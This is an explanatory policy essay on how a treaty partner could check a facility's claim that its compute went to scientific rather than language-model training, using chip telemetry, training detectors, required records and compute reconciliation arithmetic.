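Suppose the partner government asks for readings from the 2,000 chips instead of another description of the project. Without opening a file, inspectors could record the chips' power use, temperature, data traffic between chips and counts of which circuits are busy. They could then infer what kind of program was running, which engineers call workload classification. These signals usually distinguish a simulation from the training of a neural network. They are far less useful for distinguishing the training of one transformer from that of another, which is what the partner wants to do, because the facility already says it trained a transformer.

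### What differs inside the machine

A typical weather simulation gives each chip one block of the atmosphere, divided into cells. At every time step, the chip updates each cell using the values in the cells around it. Cells at the edge of a block need values from adjoining blocks, so each chip exchanges a thin layer of data with the few chips that hold those blocks. The arithmetic is usually 64-bit. Each cell needs only a few operations, so the chip spends much of its time fetching values from memory. Engineers call such a program memory-bound, and they measure this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

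A transformer in training has high arithmetic intensity because it multiplies large matrices and uses each number many times. Most of the multiplications use 8- or 16-bit numbers and run on tensor units, which are circuits built for this purpose. In the simplest way of dividing the work, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The chips then add up their corrections to the weights, so all the copies change in the same way. Data from every chip therefore has to reach all the others after each batch, at regular intervals throughout the run.

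Neither pattern always holds. Some weather simulations describe the atmosphere as a sum of waves, so every chip needs data from all the others. Quantum chemistry programs also multiply large matrices, though usually with 64-bit numbers.

### Recognising programs by their power draw

A power meter is the least intrusive instrument, because it sits outside the computer and needs no access to the software. *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, by Combs, Nazor and colleagues, reports on 255 power traces from 13 test programs run on four small computers, with the meter read once a second. The team reduced each trace to a few statistics, such as the median power divided by the minimum, and a classifier matched over 85 percent of the traces to the right program. Traces of the same program were more alike on a single type of machine than across types. The paper also cites an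 earlier study by Kamil and colleagues, who found that the power use of a broad class of processor-heavy programs looked just like that of Linpack, the benchmark that ranks supercomputers.

Supercomputer centres have reason to want such a tool because users sometimes abuse the machines. In 2014, for instance, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation computer. For *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put a single sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California and ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. Their classifier reached a precision of up to 97 percent (the share of its identifications that were right) and a recall of 95 percent (the share of a program's runs that it found). The results varied by program and were lower when several programs shared the rack.

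Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tested the same idea on one IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. Their score, which combines precision and recall, was 98 percent for benchmarks whose parts share one memory, but 85 percent for versions whose parts send each other messages. Both sets came from the same benchmark suite, so a power trace seems to depend on how programmers write a calculation as well as on the calculation itself.

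All three studies used processors rather than AI accelerators for most or all of the work, and their classifiers chose from a short list of known programs. A short list can be realistic, since Copos and Peisert note that 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80 percent of the work at many supercomputer centres. But a classifier trained on twelve programs cannot identify a thirteenth. At best it can flag a trace as unfamiliar, and it would do the same for a new scientific model.

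*Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2023) compared the power draw of simulations and machine-learning programs on Perlmutter, Berkeley Lab's large supercomputer, which has GPUs. The simulations typically drew more power on average, while the power draw of machine learning rose and fell periodically as training moved from one epoch, or pass over the data, to the next. The machine-learning programs were also scientific, so the study found a difference between computing methods, not between scientific and other work.

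The epoch pattern is at most a hint about whether a computer is training a weather model or a language model. The largest weather transformer that Subramanian and colleagues trained went through its archive 14 times in 3.3 days, or about once every six hours, whereas developers often train a large language model on most of its text only once. However, training programs of every kind also pause to save their progress or test the model, which can cause similar dips.

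Computing centres now group jobs by power mainly to manage energy, which doesn't require knowing what a program is for. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, built software that sorts the jobs on a very large supercomputer by the shape of their power profiles. *Minos* (2026) classifies GPU programs by power and performance.

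### Counters inside the chip

A GPU also records statistics, including the fraction of time that each kind of arithmetic circuit is busy. Cankur, Austin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, collected these statistics from Perlmutter every ten seconds throughout March 2025 and matched them to 75,703 jobs. Perlmutter has 7,168 A100 GPUs, or about 2,300 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the invented facility. The table groups the jobs by the circuits they used and shows the five largest groups.

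| Circuits in use | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Average GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% |
| 64-bit and tensor | 13,721 | 18% | 50% |
| 32-bit only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% |
| 32-bit and tensor | 2,694 | 4% | 46% |

Cankur and colleagues did not label the jobs as simulation or AI, so which jobs were which has to be inferred from the table. The jobs that used only 64-bit circuits are very probably simulations and other conventional science. The last row looks most like AI training, which typically combines low-precision matrix multiplication with some 32-bit arithmetic. Those jobs also used their GPUs most steadily, with a median score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means perfectly steady use, compared with 0.60 for the 64-bit-only jobs.

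The jobs in the second row are hard to classify, and that row is five times as large as the last. Some of them may be simulations that multiply big matrices, because the A100's tensor units can also handle 64-bit numbers. Others may combine a simulation with a neural network. About a fifth of all jobs did too little arithmetic to register, so the counters can't be used to classify them. Only 178 jobs used the separate 16-bit circuits, but this isn't a count of AI jobs, because the counters record 16-bit matrix multiplication under the tensor units.

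Even so, the study is encouraging for a centre that runs mostly simulations. An ordinary public supercomputer already collects the data, at a rate its users cannot change, and the data provide a plausible explanation for at least 44 percent of the jobs without anyone looking at the code.

### Messages between nodes

Berkeley Lab researchers have also tried to recognise programs by the messages that their parts exchange. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, used hundreds of gigabytes of logs from 29 scientific programs. The logs recorded each message's type, sender, receiver, size and how often it recurred. On a grid that marks which senders and receivers exchanged data, an atmospheric simulation produces a diagonal stripe, because each part exchanges messages with its immediate neighbours. Whalen and colleagues note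 that many scientific programs share this pattern, which comes from the type of equation they solve.

They therefore expected programs of the same mathematical family, which specialists call a dwarf, to be hard to tell apart. Structured grids and dense matrix algebra are two such families. The pattern can also change within a program. The molecular simulator NAMD produced different grids for different arrangements of molecules. By the same reasoning, a weather transformer and a language transformer would be hard to tell apart, since both mainly do dense matrix algebra.

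This research addressed a question close to the partner's. *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, an earlier Berkeley Lab report, discusses using such fingerprints to check whether a program matches the purpose for which its user requested computing time. In workshop slides, Peisert (2016) suggested that this might work better on scientific computers than on the internet, because activity on scientific computers is less varied and their managers understand it better. But a supercomputer's managers choose their users and know the usual programs, and a foreign inspector would start without those advantages.

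### Detecting training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, asked whether a given GPU is training a model, which is the question a training limit depends on. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need a tool of this kind. The two researchers ran 1,404 short jobs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of the jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining or scientific calculations. Once a second they read nine measurements that recent NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out of the chip.

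Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into overlapping 30-second stretches and computed 166 statistics for each, describing both the levels of the readings and how they varied. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then classified each stretch. Variation over time was necessary because arithmetic intensity alone did not reliably separate training from other work, and 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

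The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time over the whole collection. When the researchers withheld one undisguised workload at a time from the classifier's examples and tested it on that workload, its accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. It was less accurate on some training that they had deliberately disguised, and in the hardest case it caught less than half of the disguised training.

Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as inference, which is a physical reason to expect good results. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the facility's 2,000 chips would fill 250 such machines. Rahman and Tajdari think larger runs would be easier to recognise because the chips must exchange more data, but they have not tested this. Their result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. Ensuring this would require secure hardware if the chips'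 owner were the suspect.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report that predates this classifier. They judged that classifying chip activity from power and similar external measurements would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. They thought it might still be feasible, especially if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples from the same machines.

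Even a perfect version of the classifier would confirm only that the facility's chips were training a model, as the declaration says. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use first classifies a job as machine learning or not, then classifies machine learning jobs as training or inference. It does not identify the subject of the training, and these measurements may not be able to reveal it.

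### A weather transformer beside a language transformer

The designs of the two kinds of model suggest how they would compare on each signal. The table is based on a weather transformer, a language transformer of similar size, and a simulation that divides the atmosphere into a grid.

| Signal | Grid simulation | Weather transformer | Language transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number format | 64-bit | 16- or 32-bit | 8- or 16-bit |
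| Busiest circuits | 64-bit | tensor | tensor |
| What limits speed | memory | arithmetic | arithmetic |
| Traffic between chips | mostly neighbours, every time step | all chips, every weight update | all chips, every weight update |
| Data read during the run | little | a lot | very little |

The measurement in the last row is probably the best way to tell the two transformers apart. A text token is about four bytes. If a weather model tracks 70 variables as 32-bit numbers and groups the grid into four-by-four patches, each of its tokens is about 4,500 bytes, over a thousand times as much. An H100 running the facility's ten-billion-parameter model at 40 percent of the chip's peak would process about 6,600 tokens a second. At that rate, the weather model would need about 30 megabytes of new data per chip every second, and the language model about 26 kilobytes.

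A meter on the data storage could probably detect such a gap, and a very low reading would count against the facility's account. A high reading would be weaker evidence for it, because the meter records the volume of data and not its content, and a general-purpose model that also learns from images or video needs large inputs too. The test fails altogether for genome models, because one letter of DNA takes up no more space than a fragment of text. The partner would most need the test in genomics, where a large total is least suspicious.

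Some more detailed profilers record what the chip does in each small piece of a program. They might reveal, for example, the large final layer that a language model uses to choose from its vocabulary. Rahman and Tajdari report that one such method adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, which rules out continuous use. Inspectors could still profile a short sample, but that would reveal much more about the model's design, and an operator might object.

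Some scientific models would stand out without such tools because their designs are unusual. GraphCast ran at about 1 percent of peak speed in Yu and colleagues' tests, far below a transformer, so an inspector who saw its readings could be fairly confident that they didn't come from an ordinary language model. But a training detector might miss GraphCast, because GraphCast's readings look more like those of a memory-bound simulation, and the training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari name are image and language models. Scientists who have switched to plain transformers, often because transformers run faster on AI chips, have made their work harder to distinguish from language models.

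Privacy adds to the difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari chose measurements that reveal nothing about the data or the weights, so that companies and governments might accept the monitoring. But a weather transformer and a language transformer differ mainly in their data, so any signal that reliably separated them would have to reveal something about that data.

### Limiting the number format

Another approach is to restrict what the chips can do, so that inspectors have less to interpret. Article VII(4)(c) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on numerical precision. In the version of Article VII on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, the purpose of these limits is "to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". The same list includes limits on chip speed and on connections between chips, which are meant to separate inference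 from training.

A precision limit might restrict a chip to 64-bit numbers. Most climate simulations would run almost as before. AI training would still work, since 64-bit numbers can represent every value that 16-bit numbers can, but H100-class chips would run it at a thirtieth of their 16-bit speed. At 40 percent of that lower peak, the facility's 2,000 chips could do about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in sixty days, slightly less than *UberWeb*'s estimate for training the small language model Llama-3.2-3B.

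The limit could help a simulation centre avoid suspicion. The centre could lock most of its chips to 64-bit work, leave a smaller group unrestricted and explain only what that group did. The limit would hinder simulations that save time with shorter numbers, and some of the Perlmutter jobs that combined 64-bit and tensor circuits.

The limit does not help with scientific AI, because it slows a weather transformer as much as a language transformer. A limit at 32 bits would affect weather groups that already train in that format less, but language models can also train in 32-bit numbers. By its wording, the clause separates AI from everything else, so it restricts scientific AI too. A weather centre that runs both simulations and neural networks would need permission to leave some chips unrestricted, and the partner would then have the same question about those chips.

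Limiting the connections between chips could suit small scientific models better. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text in and out of a finished model but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. HealDA, which trained on eight chips, and Subramanian and colleagues' largest weather model, which trained on 64, would both fit inside one group. A group of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would do about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in sixty days, more than the ERA5 weather archive seems able to support. The group would need over two and a half years to match the facility's 4 × 10^24. The limits would slow large simulations, though, because their chips have to exchange data across the whole machine at every time step.

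### How many alarms would be real

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if a detector is 95 or 98 percent accurate. Copos and Peisert mention this problem, the base-rate fallacy, as a weakness of systems that search ordinary network traffic for anomalies.

Suppose an inspector monitors 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are prohibited. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent, so it flags 95 of the 100. It also has a specificity of 95 percent, which means that it clears 95 percent of the permitted jobs and wrongly flags the other 5 percent, or 495 of the 9,900. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 16 percent. In general,

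share of alarms that are real = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of jobs that are prohibited. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p. Its last column uses Rahman and Tajdari's results, a sensitivity of 98.9 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent.

| Prohibited jobs | Real alarms at 95% and 95% | Real alarms at 98.9% and 96.9% |
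|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 percent of their alarms were correct, but over half of the jobs in their collection were training. The figure would be much lower at a centre where training is rare. Their rates are also for 30-second stretches, and combining many stretches of one job might improve them.

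The last column still makes the inspector's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that the detector recognises prohibited jobs. The detector recognises only training, and at a scientific centre much of the training may be permitted. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are permitted scientific training and 100 are prohibited training. Even with a perfect training detector, which would flag all 2,100, fewer than 5 percent of the alarms would be violations.

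The detector is much more reliable when it clears a job. In the first example it clears 9,410 jobs, and only five of them are prohibited. A reading that shows no training is therefore good evidence for an operator's claim that it ran simulations, provided nobody has disguised the work or altered the readings.

Inspectors can also reduce false alarms by ignoring small jobs. On Perlmutter, 85 percent of jobs ran on a single node of four GPUs. If none of the 75,703 jobs had been training, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would have produced about 2,300 alarms in the month. Checking only multi-node jobs would have cut this to about 350. A single-node job at Perlmutter's 48-hour limit can do at most about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so inspectors would miss little by skipping such jobs, as long as someone added up the small jobs belonging to the same project.

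A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it also had 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, alarms from both tests would raise the chance of a real violation from 16 to about 79 percent. Repeating the same measurement on the same program isn't an independent test, because a simulation that looks like training the first time will look like it again. The second test should use different evidence, such as the operator's job logs or a check of the data.

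Readings may be more useful for checking a particular declaration than for searching thousands of jobs. Suppose the facility had trained a weather model for three weeks and a language model for the other five. A detector would report training throughout and find nothing wrong. But the language model would probably use a different amount of memory, take a different amount of time per batch and read far less data, so the records would show a break after the third week. A break can also have a legitimate cause, such as the separate last phase of GraphCast's training for longer forecasts. An honest operator would have planned such a phase and could include its date in the declaration before the run began.

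## What records would make a claim of scientific purpose checkable?

The date of a planned change in the training supports the facility's claim only if an outsider can verify that the facility recorded it before the run. Much of the facility's account is hard to verify in the same way. The partner government has a declaration, a set of readings that any transformer could have produced, and a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks far too large for a weather model. To check the claim, it needs documents that the work itself produced and that would look different if the work had been something else.

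The partner is considering two possible lies. The facility may never have trained a weather model, or it may have trained one for three weeks and a language model for the other five. The second lie would be much harder to expose because most of the paperwork would be genuine.

### Seven records and the lies they would expose

A research plan written before the run makes it hard to invent a purpose afterwards. Scientists already write such plans to compete for time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the largest American supercomputers, through INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that allocates up to 60 percent of the available time on them. Under INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, applicants have 15 pages to describe the science and the computing needs, plus a separate table listing each milestone's node-hours (a node is one computer in the cluster), storage,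 code, tasks, and start and end dates. Applications for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, so each plan is at least six months older than the computing it describes.

A normal INCITE award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, or 2 to 8 million accelerator-hours on Frontier, so teams that work at the invented facility's scale are used to this kind of planning. An operator who means to cheat can also write a plan, but must choose a false estimate of computing time in advance and defend it to people who know the field. INCITE (2026) asks reviewers of renewal requests whether the applicant has estimated the time reasonably and tied it to milestones. A weather scientist would probably object to a request for 2.9 million chip-hours to train one model on the ERA5 archive.

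The code and its settings can expose a false claim about a model's size or design. The settings file of a training program normally gives the number of parameters, the batch size, the number of steps and the number format, from which an inspector can calculate the FLOP. If the file describes a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 14 passes through ERA5, the run would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the facility would have to explain any computation beyond that. Code is weaker evidence of what the model is learning from, because a transformer program can process words or weather data with few changes. Under the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body approves a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the operator reports each change as it is made. Such a list would protect an honest facility whose readings change halfway through the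 run.

A list of the training data, with sources and sizes, is the best single guide to what kind of model the facility trained. The partner could use it to detect a language model labeled as a weather model, or a total that the data could not account for. For each dataset, the list should give the version, the number of examples, the tokens per example and the number of passes. The partner could then compare the 67 trillion tokens that the facility's total implies with an archive that supplies at most 363 billion per pass. Many scientific datasets are public, so the partner could also download its own copy. A vague entry such as "scientific web pages" would not be enough, since about half of the web text in Intern-S1's training data was off-topic.

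Article IV(2) of the MIRI draft requires operators to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, and the technical body may refuse a run if the operator doesn't give enough access. The drafters particularly want to protect health records, trade secrets and classified material. The rule would hardly affect a weather centre, but a hospital that trains a model on patients' genomes might need permission from its own regulators before giving that access.

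A scheduler, the program that queues users' jobs and assigns them to nodes, automatically logs which job had which chips, and when. If the weather model's entries cover three weeks, other entries must cover the remaining five, or the log is incomplete. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, published ten months of such logs from Lisa, a Dutch national cluster. Each of the 1.6 million entries gives the job's number, its dates, the type and number of nodes, the number of processor cores and whether the job succeeded, but not its purpose. The centre's administrators also recorded which software libraries each job loaded, which helped to separate machine learning from other work, but a weather transformer and a language transformer would probably load the same libraries.

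Some logs lack information an inspector would need. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page describes its figures for one cluster as "allocated, not measured". The scheduler records that it gave a GPU to a job, but not whether the GPU was busy. According to the university's *Value Delivered* page, the log also omits the GPU model, so an inspector could not convert GPU-hours into FLOP without other information.

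Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a training program saves at intervals so that it can restart after a crash. A facility that never trained a weather model would have no checkpoints of one. If it had trained one for only three weeks, the weather checkpoints would stop after the third week, or the later ones would hardly differ from one another. Checkpoints take little storage. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a ten-billion-parameter model takes 20 gigabytes, so daily copies for sixty days take 1.2 terabytes. By comparison, INCITE asks for a special justification only when a project's temporary storage exceeds 1,000 terabytes. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can request checkpoints, including the final model, from any run that needs approval.

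Records of failed and trial runs can be used to check the easiest excuse for missing chip time, that it was spent on experiments. For each run, the team would record the settings it changed, the chip-hours used, the accuracy reached and why the run stopped. These are probably the records scientists are least likely to keep in good order, since failed experiments rarely end up in papers. INCITE at least asks applicants to estimate in advance what development work they will do during the project, when they will do it and how much computing it will take.

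A facility that claims to have built a weather model should be able to show forecasts and usually a publication. INCITE expects researchers to acknowledge the programme in their papers and to list those papers when they reapply. In Europe, the call terms of EuroHPC JU (2024), the EU body that allocates time on publicly funded supercomputers, require a final report within three months of the end of an allocation. EuroHPC JU also expects a report from users of its AI Factories, which provide computing for AI projects. A publication shows that a project existed, but it is poor evidence of the project's size unless it gives the number of chips and days used. Weather papers often give both, and an operator that later declared ten times as much computing would contradict its own paper.

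### What supercomputing centres take on trust

INCITE projects go through two reviews. An international panel judges the science, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the project can use the machine well. Multi-year projects also face a yearly check on whether they have met their milestones. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* recommend that applicants relate the computing time they have used to their original milestones, and discuss large changes of scope with the programme manager beforehand. This is a rough form of compute reconciliation, done for reasons unrelated to arms control.

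The centres also enforce their deadlines. According to *Project Reports*, a page from ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, quarterly reports for 2026 were due on the first days of April, July and October. When a report is more than 30 days late, the project's members can no longer submit jobs. The Oak Ridge centre had a similar rule in 2013. An archived copy of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy* from that year says that a late project's jobs were suspended after one month and its members' logins after three. A treaty could use a similar penalty for late paperwork, which would be much milder than switching off a facility's chips.

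Companies with trade secrets can also take part. They pay the full cost of proprietary work and leave confidential details out of their proposals, but they go through the same peer review and reporting as everyone else.

However, INCITE's purpose is to ration computing time. It judges proposals mainly on the potential impact of the research, and reviewers have little reason to suspect that an applicant is hiding a language model. In its instructions, INCITE asks applicants for the name of their code but not for the code itself, and its questions about data are mostly about how much storage the data needs.

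Under INCITE, the research team makes the claim and the national laboratory that owns the machine keeps the log, so a team that lied about its jobs would have to fool the laboratory as well. The invented facility does both, so its log is no more trustworthy than its declaration. It would help if the facility sent copies of its logs and plans to a treaty body every quarter, because it could not then rewrite the early months after learning what its partner suspected. The copies could still be false when sent, and detecting that takes separate tests.

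### Filing one run or logging every job

The MIRI draft requires the operator of any training run above 10^22 FLOP to submit all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP before the run starts. The technical body may ask for any other document about the run. Smaller runs require no documents. The operator doesn't have to explain the model's purpose, which makes sense for a limit on size, but the draft doesn't specify what a scientist would have to submit to get an exemption. A dated research plan and a list of earlier publications would be obvious additions.

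Dean and Larsen instead want AI companies to log every job, however small, without filing anything in advance. The entry for a research job lists its owner, the type of GPU, the GPU-hours, the start and end times, the code and the datasets. It also links to any jobs that the job started, and to the AI agent that launched it, if one did. In their example, one job ran a program called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9 for 96,000 GPU-hours. If the company had labeled that job "weather model", an inspector would have reason to question the label. For jobs that run a finished model for customers, the log also records whether the results are used for training, which would help catch a company that used one model to write training data for the next.

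Companies would then publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe the random sample of about thirty "non-capabilities" projects. If a project used a share s of the GPU-hours in that category, the chance that the sample includes it is about

1 − (1 − s)^30

A project that uses 5 percent of the GPU-hours has a 79 percent chance of being drawn at least once in a report, and one that uses 1 percent has a 26 percent chance. Over six months of reports every two weeks, the 1 percent project's chance would rise to 98 percent. Splitting it into many small projects would not lower the chance that some part of it is drawn, because each draw is weighted by GPU-hours, but each part might look too minor to question. The company also writes the descriptions itself, so a draw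 exposes a false label only if somebody compares the description with the log.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish these reports through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to a channel with stronger liability, such as financial disclosures. A government that operates its own facility does not answer to shareholders or a securities regulator, so a treaty would need a different penalty for false statements.

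The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document some of this information, including where their training data came from and how much computing the training took. The EU's code of practice for such models provides a standard Model Documentation Form. A weather centre would not have to fill it in, because its model is too narrow for these rules, but it could do so voluntarily, which might be useful before a dispute begins.

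### Adding up the chip time

With these records, the partner can carry out a compute reconciliation. It needs the chip time that the facility had, the operations that the declared work required, and the speed at which the chips did them. Baker and colleagues express one version of the calculation as

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Two thousand H100s running for sixty days provide 2.88 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak, one H100 performs about 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the facility's total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

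Suppose the facility declares a genome model as large as Evo 2, which took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Dividing by the hourly figure gives 1.57 million chip-hours, or 54 percent of the total. If it instead declares a weather model of 10^22 FLOP, at the upper end of the completed weather runs, the facility could have trained it in three and a half hours, using about 7,000 chip-hours, or 0.24 percent of the total.

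Utilisation is the most uncertain number. Baker and colleagues note that chips run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak, depending on the program, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and that no simple measurement reveals the figure. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| Assumed share of peak speed | Genome model (2.2 × 10^24 FLOP) | Weather model (10^22 FLOP) |
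|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% of chip time | 0.2% of chip time |
| 40% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 72% | 0.3% |
| 22% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 1% | more time than the facility had | 10% |

If a genome team's program ran at 22 percent of peak, it would account for almost all of the accelerator time. That rate is quite possible for an honest team, since the protein model xTrimoPGLM averaged about 18 percent over the dates of its run. The weather claim would fail even at 1 percent of peak, about as slow as GraphCast, because the model would still account for only a tenth of the time.

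Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume high utilisation. Otherwise, an operator whose chips secretly ran faster than the assumption could use the spare time for something else. The assumption is unfair to honest operators with slow programs, who would appear to have unexplained hours. To limit this, they suggest basing the assumed figure on what well-run programs achieve in practice and helping operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

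The facility could also file a performance measurement before the run, as applicants to INCITE do. They must measure the performance of the code they intend to run, for example as a percentage of peak, and AI projects may also submit measurements of GPU utilisation and power. The partner could start from the facility's figure but would still need to compare it with similar programs, because an operator could slow its test down on purpose.

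In a data centre with several kinds of chip, an operator could hide work by misreporting which chips ran which jobs. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two servers. In a given time, the first can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of job A or 100 of job B. An operator could run each job on its faster server and do 400 operations, then claim the reverse assignment and declare 200. The chip-hours would match, but half of the work would be undeclared. To prevent this, inspectors could require the declared assignment to be efficient, or check the chip type in the log. Dean and Larsen's log includes the chip type, but the Chicago cluster's does not.

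### What can honestly fill the gap

If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak, the genome claim leaves about 1.3 million chip-hours unexplained. In that time the facility could do 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train Qwen3-8B, so it could have trained a useful chatbot. But a real genome project would also use chip time beyond its final run.

The chips may have been idle for some of the time. At the University of Chicago cluster, jobs received 73.5 percent of the installed GPU-hours over part of a year, and the rest were downtime or unused. The same rate at the facility would leave about 760,000 chip-hours idle, more than half of the gap. But a shared university cluster probably has more idle time than a facility devoted to one long run. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of an AI company, 7 percent of the computing is idle, including spare chips, repairs and new racks not yet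 in use. Power readings would help confirm idle time, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

Failures also waste chip time. Chu and colleagues found that machine-learning jobs on the Lisa cluster failed more often than others, and that unsuccessful jobs of all kinds used a significant amount of energy. About 85 percent of the failed machine-learning jobs ended within six minutes, and 94 percent within an hour. Nearly all of Lisa's jobs ran on a single node, so these figures are a poor guide to a run on 2,000 chips, where one broken part can stop everything. If such a run crashed once a day and saved a checkpoint every three hours, it would lose an average of an hour and a half each day, or about 6 percent. Over the whole genome run, that is roughly 100,000 chip-hours. An inspector could check the loss using the scheduler log, which records each restart, and the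 checkpoint times, which show how much work each crash destroyed.

Recomputation can make the total look too high if inspectors estimate it from power use. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass through the network and calculate them again during the backward pass. The usual formula counts each operation once. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third, so a genome model that needs 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula could use almost 3 × 10^24 on the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a limit for the ratio between the two counts. The strictest limit, one, would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient.

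Trial runs could fill the largest part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much trial computing is normal. In the weather project by Subramanian and colleagues, experiments and tuning took about 1.2 times as many GPU-hours as training the largest model. At that ratio, the genome team's trials would take 1.9 million chip-hours, more than the whole gap. But one academic project is weak evidence about a run that took about a thousand times as many operations. Teams that train very large models have a strong reason to experiment on small ones, which may lower the ratio. Inspectors would need figures from many projects to call any ratio unusual, and they can get those figures only by asking for records of trial runs.

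Experiments add little to the weather model's share of the facility's time. If they took 1.2 times as many chip-hours as the final training run, the two together would take about 15,000 chip-hours, or 0.5 percent of the total. An ensemble would be a better explanation. Scientists may train several copies of a model from different random starting weights and use the spread of their forecasts to judge how uncertain a forecast is. Fifty copies would take 12 percent of the facility's time, and about 410 would fill it. INCITE accepts ensembles and parameter sweeps (many runs with different settings) as a reason for a large award, so the explanation would not be absurd. But each copy would leave its own log entries and final weights, and the partner could ask to see some of the 410 models.

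Some unexplained time will probably remain even at honest facilities. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could respond to such ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then looking more closely at the cluster or project in question, and demanding that chips be turned off only in extreme cases. A close investigation is also expensive for the operator, who therefore has a reason to keep good records from the beginning.

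### Who should have to keep these records

Automatic records take little storage or effort. The ten months of scheduler logs from Lisa take up 26 megabytes, and a university's computing centre could send such a file every quarter without involving its researchers. Records that somebody has to write or organise, such as plans, lists of data and notes on failed experiments, take more work, which often falls to doctoral students.

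The MIRI draft would impose these burdens on small projects. Its reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about 7,000 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak, which would cost around $21,000 at $3 an hour. A university group could spend that much on one training run, and it would have to prepare the full file and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run. Most small laboratories lack the staff that large companies have to handle this. Some groups would probably stay under the threshold or give up on the larger model.

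The application process for European supercomputers already depends on the size of the request. According to slides from the ADR Association (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, researchers who want a small allocation for testing or developing code hear back within two weeks of a monthly deadline. Regular projects that need large-scale computing go through four months of peer review. Delays matter because a student's contract may run out before approval arrives.

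A compute agreement could scale its duties in the same way. The limits in this example are only illustrative, and they add up all of a project's runs, including its trials:

| Chip time for the whole project | Example | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7,000 H100-hours | HealDA's training run (about 1,600) | scheduler log, kept by the computing centre |
| 7,000 to 70,000 | the small version of AERIS (about 14,000 at 40% of peak) | log, short plan, settings and list of data |
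| Over 70,000 | Evo 2 (about 1.6 million at 40% of peak) | all seven records, with the plan filed before the run |

The limits are in chip-hours because a count of FLOP would make slow projects look small. One such project is Yu and colleagues' scaling study, which used 430,000 GPU-hours. The study is harmless, but it would need full records because a dishonest operator could describe a language model in the same terms. Its team probably had most of the material already, since the study's purpose was to run many experiments and compare them. The limits must also apply to whole projects, or an operator could split a large one into pieces that each fall just under a limit.

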